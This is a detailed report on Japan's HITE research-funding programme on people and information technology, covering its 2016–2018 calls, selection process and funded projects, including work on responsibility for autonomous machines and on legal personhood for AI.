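# Japan's HITE programme on people and information technology: its calls for proposals and funded projects, 2016–2018

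## What HITE was and what its three calls asked for

The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) was a Japanese public funding programme for research on how society and information technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), robots and internet-connected devices should adapt to each other. The Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), a centre of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), ran it. RISTEX funds what it calls "social technology". According to JST's *人と情報のエコシステム* (2016), a set of slides for that year's national AI conference, the term covers technology that combines the natural sciences with the humanities and social sciences to build new social systems. It also covers technology applied to society itself to solve problems that exist or seem likely to arise.

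HITE opened in fiscal 2016 (April 2016 to March 2017), and JST issued open calls for proposals in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Jiro Kokuryo, a professor of policy management at Keio University, led the programme as its Supervisor, setting each call's priorities and heading the selection. In 2019, JST issued a joint call with two British research councils. The Japan Sociological Society's *JST/RISTEX「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域の新規研究提案の募集* (2019) presented this call as a chance to compare Western and Japanese ideas of autonomy. The programme ended on 31 March 2024, according to JST's *About HITE R&D Focus Area*.

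### Why the ministry and JST set it up

RISTEX staff began preparing in 2015. They interviewed experts (72 in all, counting repeats), surveyed the literature and held a first workshop in June to identify problems and find possible participants. The Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology gave the formal mandate in a notice of 11 April 2016, which set out the new programme's aims. JST's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価用資料*, the reference file for HITE's mid-term evaluation, reprints the notice in full. The notice probably served mainly to confirm an existing plan, since by April RISTEX had already held two planning meetings, the first of which, on 3 March, covered the guidelines for applicants and the selection standards.

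The ministry tied HITE to the government's Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which had made a "super-smart society" a national theme under the slogan Society 5.0. It classed AI, robots and connected devices as emerging technologies because people still talked about them through competing images and metaphors and could not yet clearly see their benefits or harms. The ministry argued that experts alone could not judge such technologies, and that developers needed the subjective views of many kinds of stakeholder at the "upstream" stage, while the design was still open.

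The ministry also said that trouble follows when developers take a technology to market before hearing from society about its effects, and that regulators who step in after the trouble slow developers down. It wanted HITE's work to steer technology and industry without becoming an excessive brake. It also asked for recommendations that included minority opinions, and for a readiness to re-examine society's own norms and assumptions.

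Kokuryo expanded on the diagnosis in his preface to JST's *平成28年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発）提案募集のご案内* (2016), the guidelines for the first call. His example was privacy, which few people considered important when internet use began. It had since become a large problem that early safeguards could have kept smaller. He also blamed people who reject a technology out of vague unease, because they teach its developers to see feedback from society as an obstacle. In his account, the two sides stop talking, and then someone halts or restricts the product on ethical grounds after others have spent heavily on it. Kokuryo wrote that such cases occur here and there but named none, so his argument depends mostly on the privacy example.

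Two years later, at a briefing for applicants, Kokuryo (2018) put the argument in terms of cost. A slide in *人と情報のエコシステム（HITE）* showed four stages, from research through prototypes and deployment to mass use, with the cost of dealing with a problem rising as the technology's impact grows. The programme therefore wanted dialogue to start earlier. He also noted on the slide that problems are hard to predict and to communicate about, which makes early dialogue difficult.

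JST used the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, as a foreign model. FLI had set up a fund in January 2015 with a 10-million-dollar donation from Elon Musk, and had awarded 37 grants in five categories: computer science, law and ethics, economics, education and outreach, and policy. JST thought Japan lacked the venues, methods and trained people for such work. HITE's first list of themes looks much like FLI's categories, with the large exception that FLI funded computer science, while JST barred research on AI technology as such.

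### Najimi and the co-evolution platform

HITE's goal was a society in which people and information technology have *najimi* (なじみ), an everyday Japanese word for the familiarity and fit that grow between people, or between people and things, over time. JST officially translates it as "a harmonious relationship", which loses the sense of growing used to something. JST took its technical use of the word from a 1998 textbook on information systems by Shoji Ura and colleagues. They held that an information system includes people as well as machines, and that even the computers, taken alone, must have najimi with the activities of the organisation around them.

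In Kokuryo's account, najimi is the state reached when developers make technology more considerate of society and people also become better at understanding and using it. He expected it to speed up technical progress, since development and use would then reinforce each other. His account explains how najimi comes about but not how anyone would recognise it. JST was aware of this, and HITE's grant-holders had to help define the programme's goal. In 2016 JST asked applicants to explain what a society with najimi would look like, and it listed an index for measuring najimi among the topics it might fund.

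The programme aimed to produce a "co-evolution platform" (共進化プラットフォーム). In a 2013 book, Kokuryo had defined a platform as the tools and arrangements that support communication when different parties work together, a looser meaning than software. He built the idea on two terms.

"Protocol" meant the words and manners that make a dialogue possible. Engineers, philosophers and consumers who discuss a technology's risks need to mean the same thing by their terms, and it helps if they agree beforehand how to move towards a decision. His later prefaces use AI as an example. If AI brings benefits and disasters, people must settle who has a right to the benefits and who is responsible for the disasters. They cannot do so until engineers and everyone else understand the same thing by "right" and "responsibility", and know what mechanisms in the technology could secure them.

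"Emergence" meant the unplanned value that arises when several parties interact. Kokuryo's example was the combination of AI with connected devices, which had brought larger changes than either alone. He concluded that neither technology nor society determines the other, and that plans often don't work out as intended. He thought people should respond to this uncertainty with constant dialogue and quick correction rather than leave things to luck.

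The platform was to support a repeating cycle in which researchers identify a problem, stakeholders examine the norms and values at stake, and recommendations go to the people who design technology or rules. JST wanted this cycle running by the time HITE closed. It expected the society with najimi to come about only afterwards, as others carried on the work.

### What a grant paid for

JST offered two sizes of grant. A full project received from several million to about 10 million yen a year in direct costs, with a guideline maximum of 20 million, and JST added overheads of up to 30 per cent for the host institution. Projects ran for up to three years in principle. JST evaluated them in the third year and could extend by up to a year those that had reached practical use or looked able to reach it on their own. It could also stop a project early if the team failed to form or seemed unlikely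 to reach its goal.

The smaller grant, the feasibility study, provided up to 3 million yen for up to half a year for an idea that was good but not ready. Applicants could ask for one directly, or JST could turn down a full proposal and offer a feasibility study instead. In both cases, JST expected the recipient to apply for a full project the next year. In 2017 JST added that it might ask a team made up only of technologists, or only of scholars from the humanities and social sciences, to use the study to find partners from the other group.

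The lead researcher had to belong to an institution in Japan, such as a university, company, non-profit or local government, and had to complete research ethics training before applying. Teams were to have from a few people to about twenty.

JST commissioned the research by contract rather than merely subsidising it, which gave the Supervisor considerable power over the projects. He approved each project's plan and could change its budget, merge it with another project or end it. In all three of his prefaces, he warned applicants that he and his advisers would follow the work more closely than was usual with other grants, and he told project leaders to work with one another as well as on their own questions. In 2017 JST added to the leaders' duties a requirement to join the programme's retreats, symposia and cross-project activities.

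### The first call: a broad list of themes

The ministry's notice named five themes: law, ethics and institutions; economy and employment; education; technical responses; and foundations and methods. JST rearranged them for the 2016 call. It split law from ethics, turned "technical responses" into human-centred technology development, and moved foundations and methods from last to first as theme A, the co-evolution platform. The other five themes, B-1 to B-5, were to contribute to theme A.

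Under theme A, JST wanted methods for identifying and weighing a technology's risks and benefits, and for applying the results to design. Its examples included real-time technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely effects while it is still being developed, and re-examining social norms that hinder a technology's adoption. The law theme covered rules to prevent accidents and crimes caused by information technology. The ethics and philosophy theme included the boundary between people and machines, and the place of the individual in a connected society. For economy and employment, JST suggested institutions to keep inequality from widening, as well as studies of work, productivity and business models in an age of robots.

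The education theme covered teaching the public, including children, to benefit from technology without being harmed by it, and training people to give engineers useful feedback. The last theme, human-centred development, called for researchers to join actual engineering projects funded from elsewhere. One of its examples was disclosing algorithms so that systems do not become black boxes.

Applicants could combine themes or propose something outside them. JST excluded only research on AI, robots or connected devices as technologies, and proposals whose team or plan showed no cooperation between the natural sciences and the humanities or social sciences, or none with stakeholders.

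### The second call: a narrower subject and five outputs

Kokuryo opened JST's *平成29年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発）提案募集のご案内* (2017) by saying that the basic concern had not changed. He then announced three changes and gave a fault in the first call as the reason for each.

The first fault, Kokuryo wrote, was that the 2016 call did not make clear which technologies and problems it meant, and some excellent proposals had failed as a result. HITE would now concentrate on machines, including pure software, that people regard as learning, judging or even reproducing themselves without their makers' direct intervention, and on the social problems that follow when this forces a fundamental rethinking of the human role. He left open whether such autonomy is real, and invited applicants to work on what autonomy is and whether a machine can have any apart from its maker's intentions.

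The new focus brought new exclusions. JST still excluded research on the technologies themselves, and now also excluded projects that used information technology to solve a social problem and projects on information technology in general that involved no autonomous learning, judgement or self-reproduction. The last exclusion would seem to rule out research on privacy on the ordinary internet, which Kokuryo had given in 2016 as an example of a problem that people noticed too late, unless the applicant could bring in an autonomous system. The 2017 call no longer listed teams without cooperation across disciplines among its exclusions, though wide participation remained among the selection criteria.

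The second fault was the phrase "co-evolution platform" itself. Kokuryo conceded that it was abstract and had left unclear what, concretely, the programme meant to leave behind. He replaced it with five outputs:

1. Methods for feeding society's demands back into the development of information technology, such as technology assessment alongside development.
2. Methods for improving literacy, which meant both the public's grasp of technology and developers' grasp of society. Art and games counted as well as text, and one suggestion was a course on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) that researchers would take before they build highly autonomous systems.
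3. Mechanisms by which policymakers and designers of business models can keep pace with technical progress, for instance by assessing AI's effect on jobs and using the result in employment policy or redistribution.
4. A community of people able to take part in the dialogue between technology and society, including the next generation of researchers.
5. Shared concepts on which that dialogue can rest, autonomy among them.

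Applicants could develop these within a particular engineering project, but Kokuryo wanted general models that others could use later. Each proposal also had to name a "client" for its output.

His third reason was that the first round had produced too little on employment, the economy and management, despite wide public concern about them, and no programme for improving literacy. He also found the more basic studies lacking a contribution from religious studies. He thought the community of researchers willing to join the dialogue still needed building, above all in the humanities and social sciences. Proposals on these neglected subjects would have a slight advantage.

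### The third call: the same scope, with gaps to fill

In JST's *平成30年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発）提案募集のご案内* (2018), Kokuryo kept the previous year's subject, and JST repeated the three exclusions. Only the fourth of the five outputs changed. JST replaced the "community" of people who take part in dialogue with the building of a platform for dialogue, and added the task of getting project results to people who might use them. The change fits a programme in its third year, with results on the way and a need for ways to share them.

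The priorities again reflected gaps in the earlier rounds. Kokuryo named law and economics, and safety, as possible themes. He also asked for conceptual work on najimi, or how humans and machines might live together, because the term still had no settled meaning after two years. His most specific request was for literacy programmes for the groups JST expected to use HITE's outputs: developers, citizens and users, designers of business models, and policymakers. He wrote that this could be a new magazine for the public, or a training course for policymakers or developers with a business model that could sustain it. Either could also help build the research community, which he called the programme's greatest continuing concern. Religious studies were no longer among his priorities, although JST kept problems arising from religious and cultural differences as an example under the fifth output.

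JST offered no feasibility studies in 2018. Kokuryo's preface does not explain the change, but the reason was probably timing. JST planned to take on new projects only in HITE's first three years, so the original plan included no later call that a study begun in late 2018 could lead into.

### How JST chose

Each of the three calls drew between 50 and 67 applications, and all used the same selection process. Kokuryo and his advisers reviewed the written proposals, then interviewed the lead researchers of those that passed, who had to present their plans in person. Kokuryo then met the candidates for funding to explain the conditions of the award. JST made the formal decision based on his selection and could call on outside reviewers where needed.

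| Stage | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call open | 14 June to 5 August | 14 April to 8 June | 13 April to 13 June |
| Document review meeting | 13 September | 28 July | 17 July |
| Interviews | 3 and 6 October | 15 and 16 August | 21 and 22 August |
| Meetings with the Supervisor | 13 and 17 October | 29 August and 4 September | 10 September |

By May 2018 Kokuryo had a deputy, Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo's graduate school of law and politics, and eleven advisers. Most of the advisers were academics, but they included a director of the Japan Consumers' Association and a researcher from the Mitsubishi Research Institute, in line with JST's promise to balance research, industry, government and citizens. JST's conflict-of-interest rules barred evaluators from assessing proposals by relatives, close collaborators, direct competitors, or colleagues in the same department,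 laboratory or company. The rules also covered close teacher-student ties and direct employment, and JST could exclude any other evaluator it judged to have a conflict of interest.

For the first call JST published 21 criteria, lettered a to u. The first was whether the project would contribute to the co-evolution platform. Several dealt with need and vision, and required applicants to identify the stakeholders whom a technology might affect, describe a society with najimi, and say who would use which result to bring that society closer. Others covered the plan, the team, the budget, management and the likely spread of the results. Two criteria were demanding for a three-year project. Its results had to be clear and effective evidence for legislators and ministries, and also general enough to apply to other technologies or organisations. It would be hard for a study of the concept of responsibility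 to produce such evidence, even though philosophy was one of the themes. Under the last criterion, u, JST gave extra credit to teams involved from the upstream stage of a technology's development.

In 2017 JST regrouped the criteria under five headings: contribution to the five outputs, need and originality, soundness of the plan, soundness of the team, and impact and potential for wider use. The headings covered 17 items, and three more earned bonus points. Two of the bonus items, cooperation with other research projects and international reach, had been ordinary criteria the year before. The third was for applicants who already held other competitive funding to develop information technology.

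JST also dropped three items: affected stakeholders, a vision of najimi, and credit for upstream involvement. The programme description still covered the first two, but dropping the third was strange for a programme founded on early feedback. Perhaps JST meant the new bonus for teams with development funding to replace it, since such teams would have developers at hand. The bonus is a rough substitute, because the design of a funded development project may already be settled.

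The 2018 criteria repeat those of 2017 almost word for word. JST kept the same headings and bonuses but changed the wording about the "client" of a project's output to refer to the people who would use its results.

JST published no weights for the criteria, and none of the three lists mentions neglected topics. But JST told applicants that it would apply the criteria with Kokuryo's preface in mind and would consider the balance of the whole portfolio. In 2016 this meant the spread across themes and contributions to the platform, and from 2017 it meant the spread across the five outputs. A proposal on employment or literacy could therefore have an advantage if other applicants had not covered that topic.

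## Who applied and who was funded

Over the three calls, JST received 159 proposals for full projects and funded 18, about one in nine. The success rate rose each year, according to the figures in JST's reference file for the mid-term evaluation.

| Call | Project proposals | Interviews | Projects funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 | 10 | 5 | 9% |
| 2017 | 55 | 19 | 6 | 11% |
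| 2018 | 50 | 17 | 7 | 14% |
| Total | 159 | 46 | 18 | 11% |

The number of interviews nearly doubled after the first year, although the number of proposals hardly changed, probably because fewer proposals missed the point of the programme. In its activity report of December 2018, JST wrote that many applicants in 2016 had offered to solve a social problem with information technology, when HITE wanted them to look for problems that the technology might cause. Reviewers disqualified proposals that didn't contribute to the co-evolution platform and didn't assess them further. Even some advisers were unsure about this distinction until Kokuryo explained it during the selection meetings.

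Most rejections in 2016 came at the written review. JST interviewed ten project applicants, gave five of them a project and gave four others a feasibility study instead, so it seems to have rejected only one after the interview. It rejected nine of the 19 interviewed in 2017 and ten of the 17 interviewed in 2018, when it offered no feasibility studies.

### Feasibility studies and second attempts

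JST received 24 proposals for feasibility studies, 13 in 2016 and 11 in 2017, and funded two of them, both in 2016. The other eight of the ten studies it funded went to teams that had applied for a full project. Only one in twelve proposals for the smaller grant therefore won any money, while more than one in six project proposals in the same two years won either a project or a study.

Five of the ten study teams won a full project in the next call. At least half of those that reapplied therefore succeeded, compared with about one in eight of all project proposals in 2017 and 2018. The studies may not explain the difference, since reviewers had already judged these teams promising.

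The proposals did change along the way:

- **Kazuya Matsuura**, then at Shumei University, used a 2016 study to examine the concept of responsibility in an advanced information society. The 2017 project, from Toyo University, concentrated on autonomous machines, the subject of that year's call.
- **Ryuma Shineha** of Seijo University began with a trial version of an online platform for finding and debating the issues that AI and connected devices raise. The 2017 project added molecular robots, tiny machines built from biological molecules.
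- **Akihiko Konagaya** of the Tokyo Institute of Technology had surveyed how law, ethics, economics and education could approach molecular robots. HITE's managers encouraged Konagaya and Shineha to work together during their studies, and the two won separate but linked projects in 2017.
- **Isamu Yamamoto** of Keio University used a 2017 study to prepare research on how people and AI systems divide up tasks at work. The 2018 project extended this to the whole labour market.
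- **Koji Kitamura** of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) started with monitoring technology in nurseries and care homes. The 2018 project kept only the care homes and took up the problem of staff who trust the technology too much or too little.

The other five studies did not lead to a HITE project in these calls. In 2016 Shigeharu Teshima of Nagoya University studied how to manage social experiments with road-traffic systems. Mizuki Oka of the University of Tsukuba set out to build a community that would use artificial life (software that generates lifelike patterns) to support human creativity. Fumihide Tanaka, also at Tsukuba, looked at how to involve different stakeholders in developing robots for teaching and childcare. In 2017 Hiroshi Kawakami of Kyoto University studied how medical staff find and judge information, and Daiji Kawaguchi of the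 University of Tokyo studied which kinds of work AI replaces and which it complements.

In 2017 JST also funded two teams it had rejected in 2016, Takako Yoshida's and Minoru Asada's. Asada's team had first applied under a different leader. JST said its feedback on the failed proposals had helped improve both. Counting the three former study teams, at least five of the six projects funded in 2017 grew out of proposals from the year before, even though the 2017 call had a new scope. Only Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii's project seems to have been new.

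A survey that JST commissioned in mid-2018 somewhat supports the idea that the selection process shaped the proposals. Of 49 researchers in the first two cohorts, 38 said that HITE's activities around the time of selection had influenced their proposals or plans at least to some degree. The advisers thought the interviews and the meetings with Kokuryo helped most, while the researchers more often named HITE's workshops. But the survey covered only people whom JST had funded, and they had reason to think well of the process.

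### The 18 projects

The table gives institutions as of December 2018 and the planned direct costs of the whole grant. The disciplines are a judgement based mainly on each leader's post and JST's summary of the project, not an official classification.

| Cohort | Leader | Institution | Leader's discipline | Theme | Million yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Arisa Ema | University of Tokyo | Science and technology studies | Helping researchers notice differing values | 34.6 |
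| 2016 | Hideyuki Ando | Osaka University | Information science | Guidelines for technology that supports Japanese forms of wellbeing | 38.6 |
| 2016 | Seiji Bito | Tokyo Medical Center | Medicine | How people use health information in decisions | 15.9 |
| 2016 | Yuichi Washida | Hitotsubashi University | Management | Scenarios of the information society around 2040 | 17.4 |
| 2016 | Fumio Shimpo | Keio University | Law | Legal, economic and business institutions for AI and robots | 45.6 |
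| 2017 | Takako Yoshida | Tokyo Institute of Technology | Engineering and psychology | Whether users feel that they or the machine acted | 36.6 |
| 2017 | Kazuya Matsuura | Toyo University | Philosophy | A concept of responsibility for autonomous machines | 20.0 |
| 2017 | Minoru Asada | Osaka University | Robotics | Legal personhood for AI | 51.3 |
| 2017 | Ryuma Shineha | Seijo University | Science and technology studies | Real-time technology assessment | 29.4 |
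| 2017 | Akihiko Konagaya | Tokyo Institute of Technology | Information science | ELSI of molecular robots | 26.5 |
| 2017 | Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii | University of Tokyo | Information science | Statistical tests of AI, and its use in investment | 45.8 |
| 2018 | Ryosuke Shibasaki | University of Tokyo | Spatial information science | Wise use of personal data that people can move between services | 47.7 |
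| 2018 | Koiti Hasida | University of Tokyo | Information science | Public acceptance of systems for sharing personal data | 29.0 |
| 2018 | Isamu Yamamoto | Keio University | Labour economics | Effects of new technology on work | 64.0 |
| 2018 | Takayuki Suzuki | University of Tokyo | Philosophy | An updated philosophy of AI | 15.9 |
| 2018 | Hirotaka Osawa | University of Tsukuba | Information engineering | Science fiction and the design of AI | 25.1 |
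| 2018 | Masahiko Shoji | International University of Japan | Information society studies | Media for dialogue between technology and society | 35.6 |
| 2018 | Koji Kitamura | AIST | Engineering | Monitoring AI in care homes | 17.5 |

JST planned to spend 597 million yen in direct costs on the projects, most of which were to run for three and a half years, and another 26 million on the feasibility studies. Yamamoto's grant was the largest, at four times the size of Suzuki's, the smallest. This is roughly what one would expect, since Yamamoto planned repeated national surveys of workers and Suzuki's work was mostly philosophical.

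### Institutions and people

JST published the affiliation, sex and age of its applicants but counted project and study proposals together. The totals therefore come to 183 and count anyone who applied twice as two applicants.

| Type of institution | Applicants | Project leaders |
|---|---|---|
| National universities | 92 (50%) | 11 (61%) |
| Private universities | 61 (33%) | 5 (28%) |
| Local public universities | 6 (3%) | 0 |
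| Public research or medical bodies | 15 (8%) | 2 (11%) |
| Others, including companies and non-profits | 9 (5%) | 0 |

If JST had made awards in proportion to applications, national universities would have had nine projects and private universities six. With only 18 awards, the differences from the actual totals are too small to suggest that reviewers preferred one type of institution. Companies and non-profits had no project leaders mainly because they hardly applied. Applicants in the "others" group fell from six in 2016 to two in 2017 and one in 2018. One adviser said in JST's survey that the programme's publicity was aimed mostly at universities and needed to reach companies.

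Five of the 18 leaders were at the University of Tokyo, including three of the seven in 2018. JST's figures don't separate applicants by university, so it is unclear whether the university's researchers did unusually well or applied in large numbers. Sixteen of the leaders worked in or around Tokyo, counting Tsukuba, and the other two were at Osaka University. JST held its own applicant briefings only in Tokyo and Kyoto, but it also presented HITE at the national AI conferences in Kitakyushu and Nagoya.

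Some successful applicants were close colleagues of the people running the programme. Shimpo was in the same faculty at Keio as Kokuryo. Shoji worked at the same research centre as one adviser, Kaoru Sunada, and Suzuki in the same graduate school as another, Yukihiro Nobuhara. JST's conflict-of-interest rules should have kept evaluators from assessing colleagues this close. The overlaps are not very surprising, since the field was small in Japan, but they show how far HITE depended on a few institutions.

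Women submitted 30 of the 183 proposals, or 16 per cent, and their share fell from 19 per cent in 2016 to 14 per cent in 2018. At least three of the 18 project leaders were women (Ema, Yoshida and Tanaka-Ishii), about the same proportion, and all three were in the first two cohorts. Most applicants were in their forties or fifties, 30 were in their thirties, and none were younger. JST did not give the ages of the people it funded, but only eight of the 18 were full professors. Ema was a project lecturer and Osawa an assistant professor, so junior researchers could win funding.

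Half of the leaders came from information science or engineering. Six were social scientists, counting those in law and in science and technology studies, two were philosophers and one was a doctor. Only one of the five leaders in 2016 was a technologist, compared with eight of the 13 in the next two cohorts, even though Kokuryo had asked in 2017 for more researchers from the humanities and social sciences. However, a leader's field is a poor guide to a project's content. Asada, a roboticist, led a project on how the law should treat AI.

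### How well the awards matched the calls

Applicants in 2016 could choose up to two of the six themes. Fifty chose the co-evolution platform and 29 chose human-centred technology development, but only eight chose education and five chose law. JST did not insist on a balanced set of projects that year, but it still covered every theme except education, where it funded only Fumihide Tanaka's feasibility study.

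Because the 2017 call had a narrower subject, three of that year's six projects (Yoshida's, Matsuura's and Asada's) examined who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm. They approached the question from psychology, philosophy and law. JST had also asked for five outputs, but it funded no project to build a community for dialogue and little on literacy. Another call was still to come, so it chose to wait rather than fund weaker proposals.

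In 2018 Kokuryo appealed for proposals on dialogue, and that category went from the least popular to the most popular. Shoji's project filled the gap. Its team included Arina Tsukada, the editor who had worked on HITE's own booklets. JST wanted the project to become a self-supporting academic outlet by the end of the grant. This was close to the new magazine Kokuryo had suggested. None of the seven projects centred on Kokuryo's other suggestion, a training course for policymakers or developers.

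Employment was a priority in 2017, but the only awards that year mainly about work were Yamamoto's and Kawaguchi's feasibility studies. Apart from these studies, HITE funded only one project mainly about employment, Yamamoto's in 2018, though Washida also planned to examine how far AI would replace marketing work. Employment received a larger share of the funding than of the awards because Yamamoto's grant was large.

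**Religion.** Kokuryo also asked in 2017 for a contribution from religious studies. None of the 18 projects or ten feasibility studies was about religion, and JST's summaries of them do not mention it. The closest were perhaps Ando's work on Japanese ideas of wellbeing and Matsuura's on the history of thought about responsibility. From 2017 JST did list "techno-animism" and "mindfulness" among the keywords meant to suggest what najimi might be, so there was interest in the subject.

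The projects on personal data led by Shibasaki and Hasida are hard to reconcile with the 2018 call's focus on autonomous machines. Shibasaki planned to study what happens when people use a right to data portability to gather the records that different companies hold on them. Hasida wanted to design and test a system that lets individuals control the use of their own data. JST's summaries of both projects mention neither AI nor autonomous machines.

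JST said it chose the two projects because managing personal data had become a pressing issue after the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, took effect. The regulation took effect in May 2018, while the call was open. JST probably stretched its scope to include a subject it considered urgent. The fact that many AI systems learn from personal data could justify the choice, but the same reasoning would admit almost any research on data. The two projects received about a third of the funding for the 2018 cohort.

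### What the official evaluations concluded

RISTEX's evaluation committee of eight outside experts reviewed HITE in March 2019 and April 2024, and approved of the selection both times. JST's mid-term evaluation reported that the programme had responded flexibly to off-topic proposals in the first year, contacted researchers individually about subjects it lacked, and largely covered the range of projects it had planned. JST's final evaluation praised HITE for sorting projects into five categories and appealing for proposals where there were too few.

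This is fairly weak evidence of balance. The committee worked from HITE's own activity reports and a presentation by Kokuryo, and the five categories were so broad that a programme could cover all of them and still have nothing on religion. The committee did not discuss the concentration of projects around Tokyo or the fit of the personal-data projects. In 2019 it asked for companies and non-profits to join the projects or the management, but JST had already made all the awards from these three calls.

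The committee had more doubts about what the programme was for. In 2019 it found najimi too abstract and the final form of the co-evolution platform unclear. It wanted to know who would take part in the platform, at what stage of a technology's development, and who would use it after HITE closed. It also thought HITE had done too little to get projects working with the intended users of their results. One researcher was harsher in JST's 2018 survey, writing that the programme's managers did not know who those users were and that HITE hardly differed from an ordinary research grant.

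At mid-term, the committee saw cooperation between projects as the programme's main strength. It judged the exchanges much livelier than in other RISTEX programmes, and partly credited the annual retreats and the booklets, for which researchers from different projects interviewed or debated one another.

By 2024 the committee was more satisfied with najimi, which HITE had developed into the idea that technology and institutions continually change together. The committee suggested that leaving the term undefined might have attracted a wider range of proposals. Kokuryo had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the unclear wording of the first call. Both could be right, since a vague call may attract more kinds of proposal and also more proposals that miss the point.

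By the end of the programme, HITE's management had concluded that HITE itself was the co-evolution platform. The committee valued the list of components and functions that HITE had drawn up from this experience, but considered the original goal too vague to judge whether the programme had met it. It thought the projects had tested prototypes of parts of a platform, and it saw no clear prospect of anyone keeping the platform going. It also could not tell from HITE's report how the management judged the results of individual projects.

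Generative AI spread rapidly from 2022, after JST had chosen all the projects and when most were over. The committee also regretted that HITE had not covered it more fully in the time and budget that remained, and asked RISTEX to consider funding that lets programmes reorganise or extend their projects when a technology changes this quickly.

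## Projects that worked by argument, scenarios and public deliberation

Ten of the 18 projects relied mainly on argument, imagined futures or group discussion. Matsuura, Asada and Shimpo dealt with responsibility and law, and their projects have the fullest record of results. Shineha, Konagaya and Washida planned ways to spot a technology's problems early. Ema, Suzuki, Osawa and Shoji worked on the values, concepts, stories and media through which people discuss technology.

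### Responsibility without free will

Kazuya Matsuura, a specialist in Aristotle, wanted a concept of responsibility that lay people could accept when an autonomous machine causes harm. The feasibility study of 2016–17 aimed to collect the ideas of responsibility found in law, education and the history of thought. The full project, which ran from October 2017 to March 2021, started from the question of what a machine would need before people could give it the same rights and responsibilities as a human being. People can then ask who should supply whatever the machine lacks.

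Matsuura gave two examples in the final report to JST. Some societies hold people responsible only if they could have acted otherwise, so after an accident those societies would need to identify someone involved with the machine who had that choice. In a culture where forgiveness requires remorse, someone might have to feel remorse on the machine's behalf.

The team had three groups, for philosophy, information technology and social institutions. They took up ownership, retribution, causation and explanation, and emotion and the body in turn. On each theme they reported what machines could do, what the law was and how philosophers from different traditions would view it.

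Ownership matters because someone who owns nothing can't pay compensation. On a Kantian view, a machine can't own things because it is not a moral subject. In Aristotle's account, people form a society by sharing what they need to survive, such as food, and the team thought humans and machines could hardly share in this way. Jainism treats possession itself as a source of harm, so it might count in a machine's favour that it doesn't need property.

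The team also discussed its questions with the public. At a symposium in the first year, specialists explained how machines worked, but the audience's questionnaires showed that people wanted to know what the technology was worth to them. In fiscal 2018 the team staged a mock trial about a filmed accident involving a self-driving car. Most of the audience placed responsibility on the manufacturer or the people in the car, and few thought of placing it on the machine. At later discussions, including philosophy cafés, members of the public talked about the victim's pain and compensation, while legal experts talked about what society as a whole required. Such events are good for learning people's reasons but a poor guide to how common an opinion is, since the people who come are probably more interested in the subject than most.

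In Matsuura's analysis, responsibility has four parts: who owes, to whom, what, and in return for what. A company, for example, owes the victims of its pollution compensation for the harm. There is no responsibility if the first party can't provide what is owed, so a doctor can't have a responsibility to bring a dead patient back to life. Free will normally helps identify the first party, because people stop tracing causes once they reach a free decision. This becomes difficult when a person and a machine act together. The passenger, the car's designer and its programmer may all have contributed to a crash, with no single decision behind it.

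The team's provisional solution was to look at the character or tendencies of whatever caused the accident. Companies and machines can have tendencies, and perhaps a driver and car acting together can too. The team also thought that if a machine's behaviour is partly probabilistic, people should judge it over a long period. They would judge a self-driving car more by how it usually drives than by what it did just before one crash.

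The proposal leaves part of Matsuura's own analysis incomplete. A car may have dangerous tendencies, but it owns nothing, so people still have to decide who pays. Matsuura said that whether a machine could be the first party needed separate discussion. Matsuura also conceded that the project hardly met its goal of providing a basis for law, because existing institutions rest on the view of human beings that the proposal abandons.

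In April 2021 JST's evaluators called the results limited. They found the concept too undeveloped to use, and could not tell whether the team had tested it properly. They also said the team had not explained in plain terms why people needed a new view of human beings, a serious weakness in a project meant to persuade lay people. But they valued the way the project had recruited scholars of Greek, Indian, Japanese and French thought, few of whom had worked on technology before. In a published conversation, Matsuura, Takako Yoshida and Tatsuhiko Inatani, a Kyoto University law professor on Asada's team, had argued that the modern view of human beings was inadequate for governing AI. The evaluators credited this conversation with shaping HITE's later events and its joint call with Britain.

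The team's joint book, *ロボットをソーシャル化する* ("Making Robots Social"), published in January 2021, covers "ten points" drawn mainly from the first half of the project. Naoe (2025) continues this line of thought in *Transformation of the Concept of Responsibility in Human-Artifacts Networks*, which argues that networks of people and artefacts are beyond human prediction and control, and that the idea of an autonomous individual can't close the resulting "responsibility gap". Makoto Usami, a member of Matsuura's team, led a later RISTEX project on AI and autonomy, which JST funded until March 2025.

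### Legal personhood for AI

Minoru Asada's team asked whether the law should treat some AI systems as persons. Courts usually ask whether a developer or user failed in a duty to avoid harm. But a system that keeps learning may act in ways its developer could neither foresee nor control. Holding the developer liable anyway may in effect forbid the technology. A new legal status, "electronic personhood", might let the law assign some responsibility to the machine itself.

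Asada planned to distinguish three levels of autonomy, based on whether a system has purposes and whether it can rewrite them. The team would match each level to a legal treatment and test its proposals in a mock trial with an android. According to Asada's annual report to JST, the group studying the conditions for personhood dissolved on 31 August 2018, and Inatani's group on legal responsibility took over its subject. Asada's final report to JST treats autonomy as a matter of degree and describes neither an android trial nor a finished scheme of three levels.

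On the engineering side, Asada proposed five steps by which a robot might come to qualify for legal status:

1. Engineers give the robot a circuit for feeling pain.
2. It learns to feel the pain of others, through a system modelled on the mirror neurons that respond both to one's own actions and to other people's.
3. It develops empathy and sympathy.
4. A basic morality emerges, as the robot learns to avoid causing pain.
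5. It acquires a sense of ethics, and people can then discuss whether it should be a legal agent.

The team had developed a soft sensor that could distinguish ordinary touch from painful contact, but the rest remained a conceptual model. Asada concluded that the fifth step was too remote and that discussing the law for existing kinds of AI was more productive.

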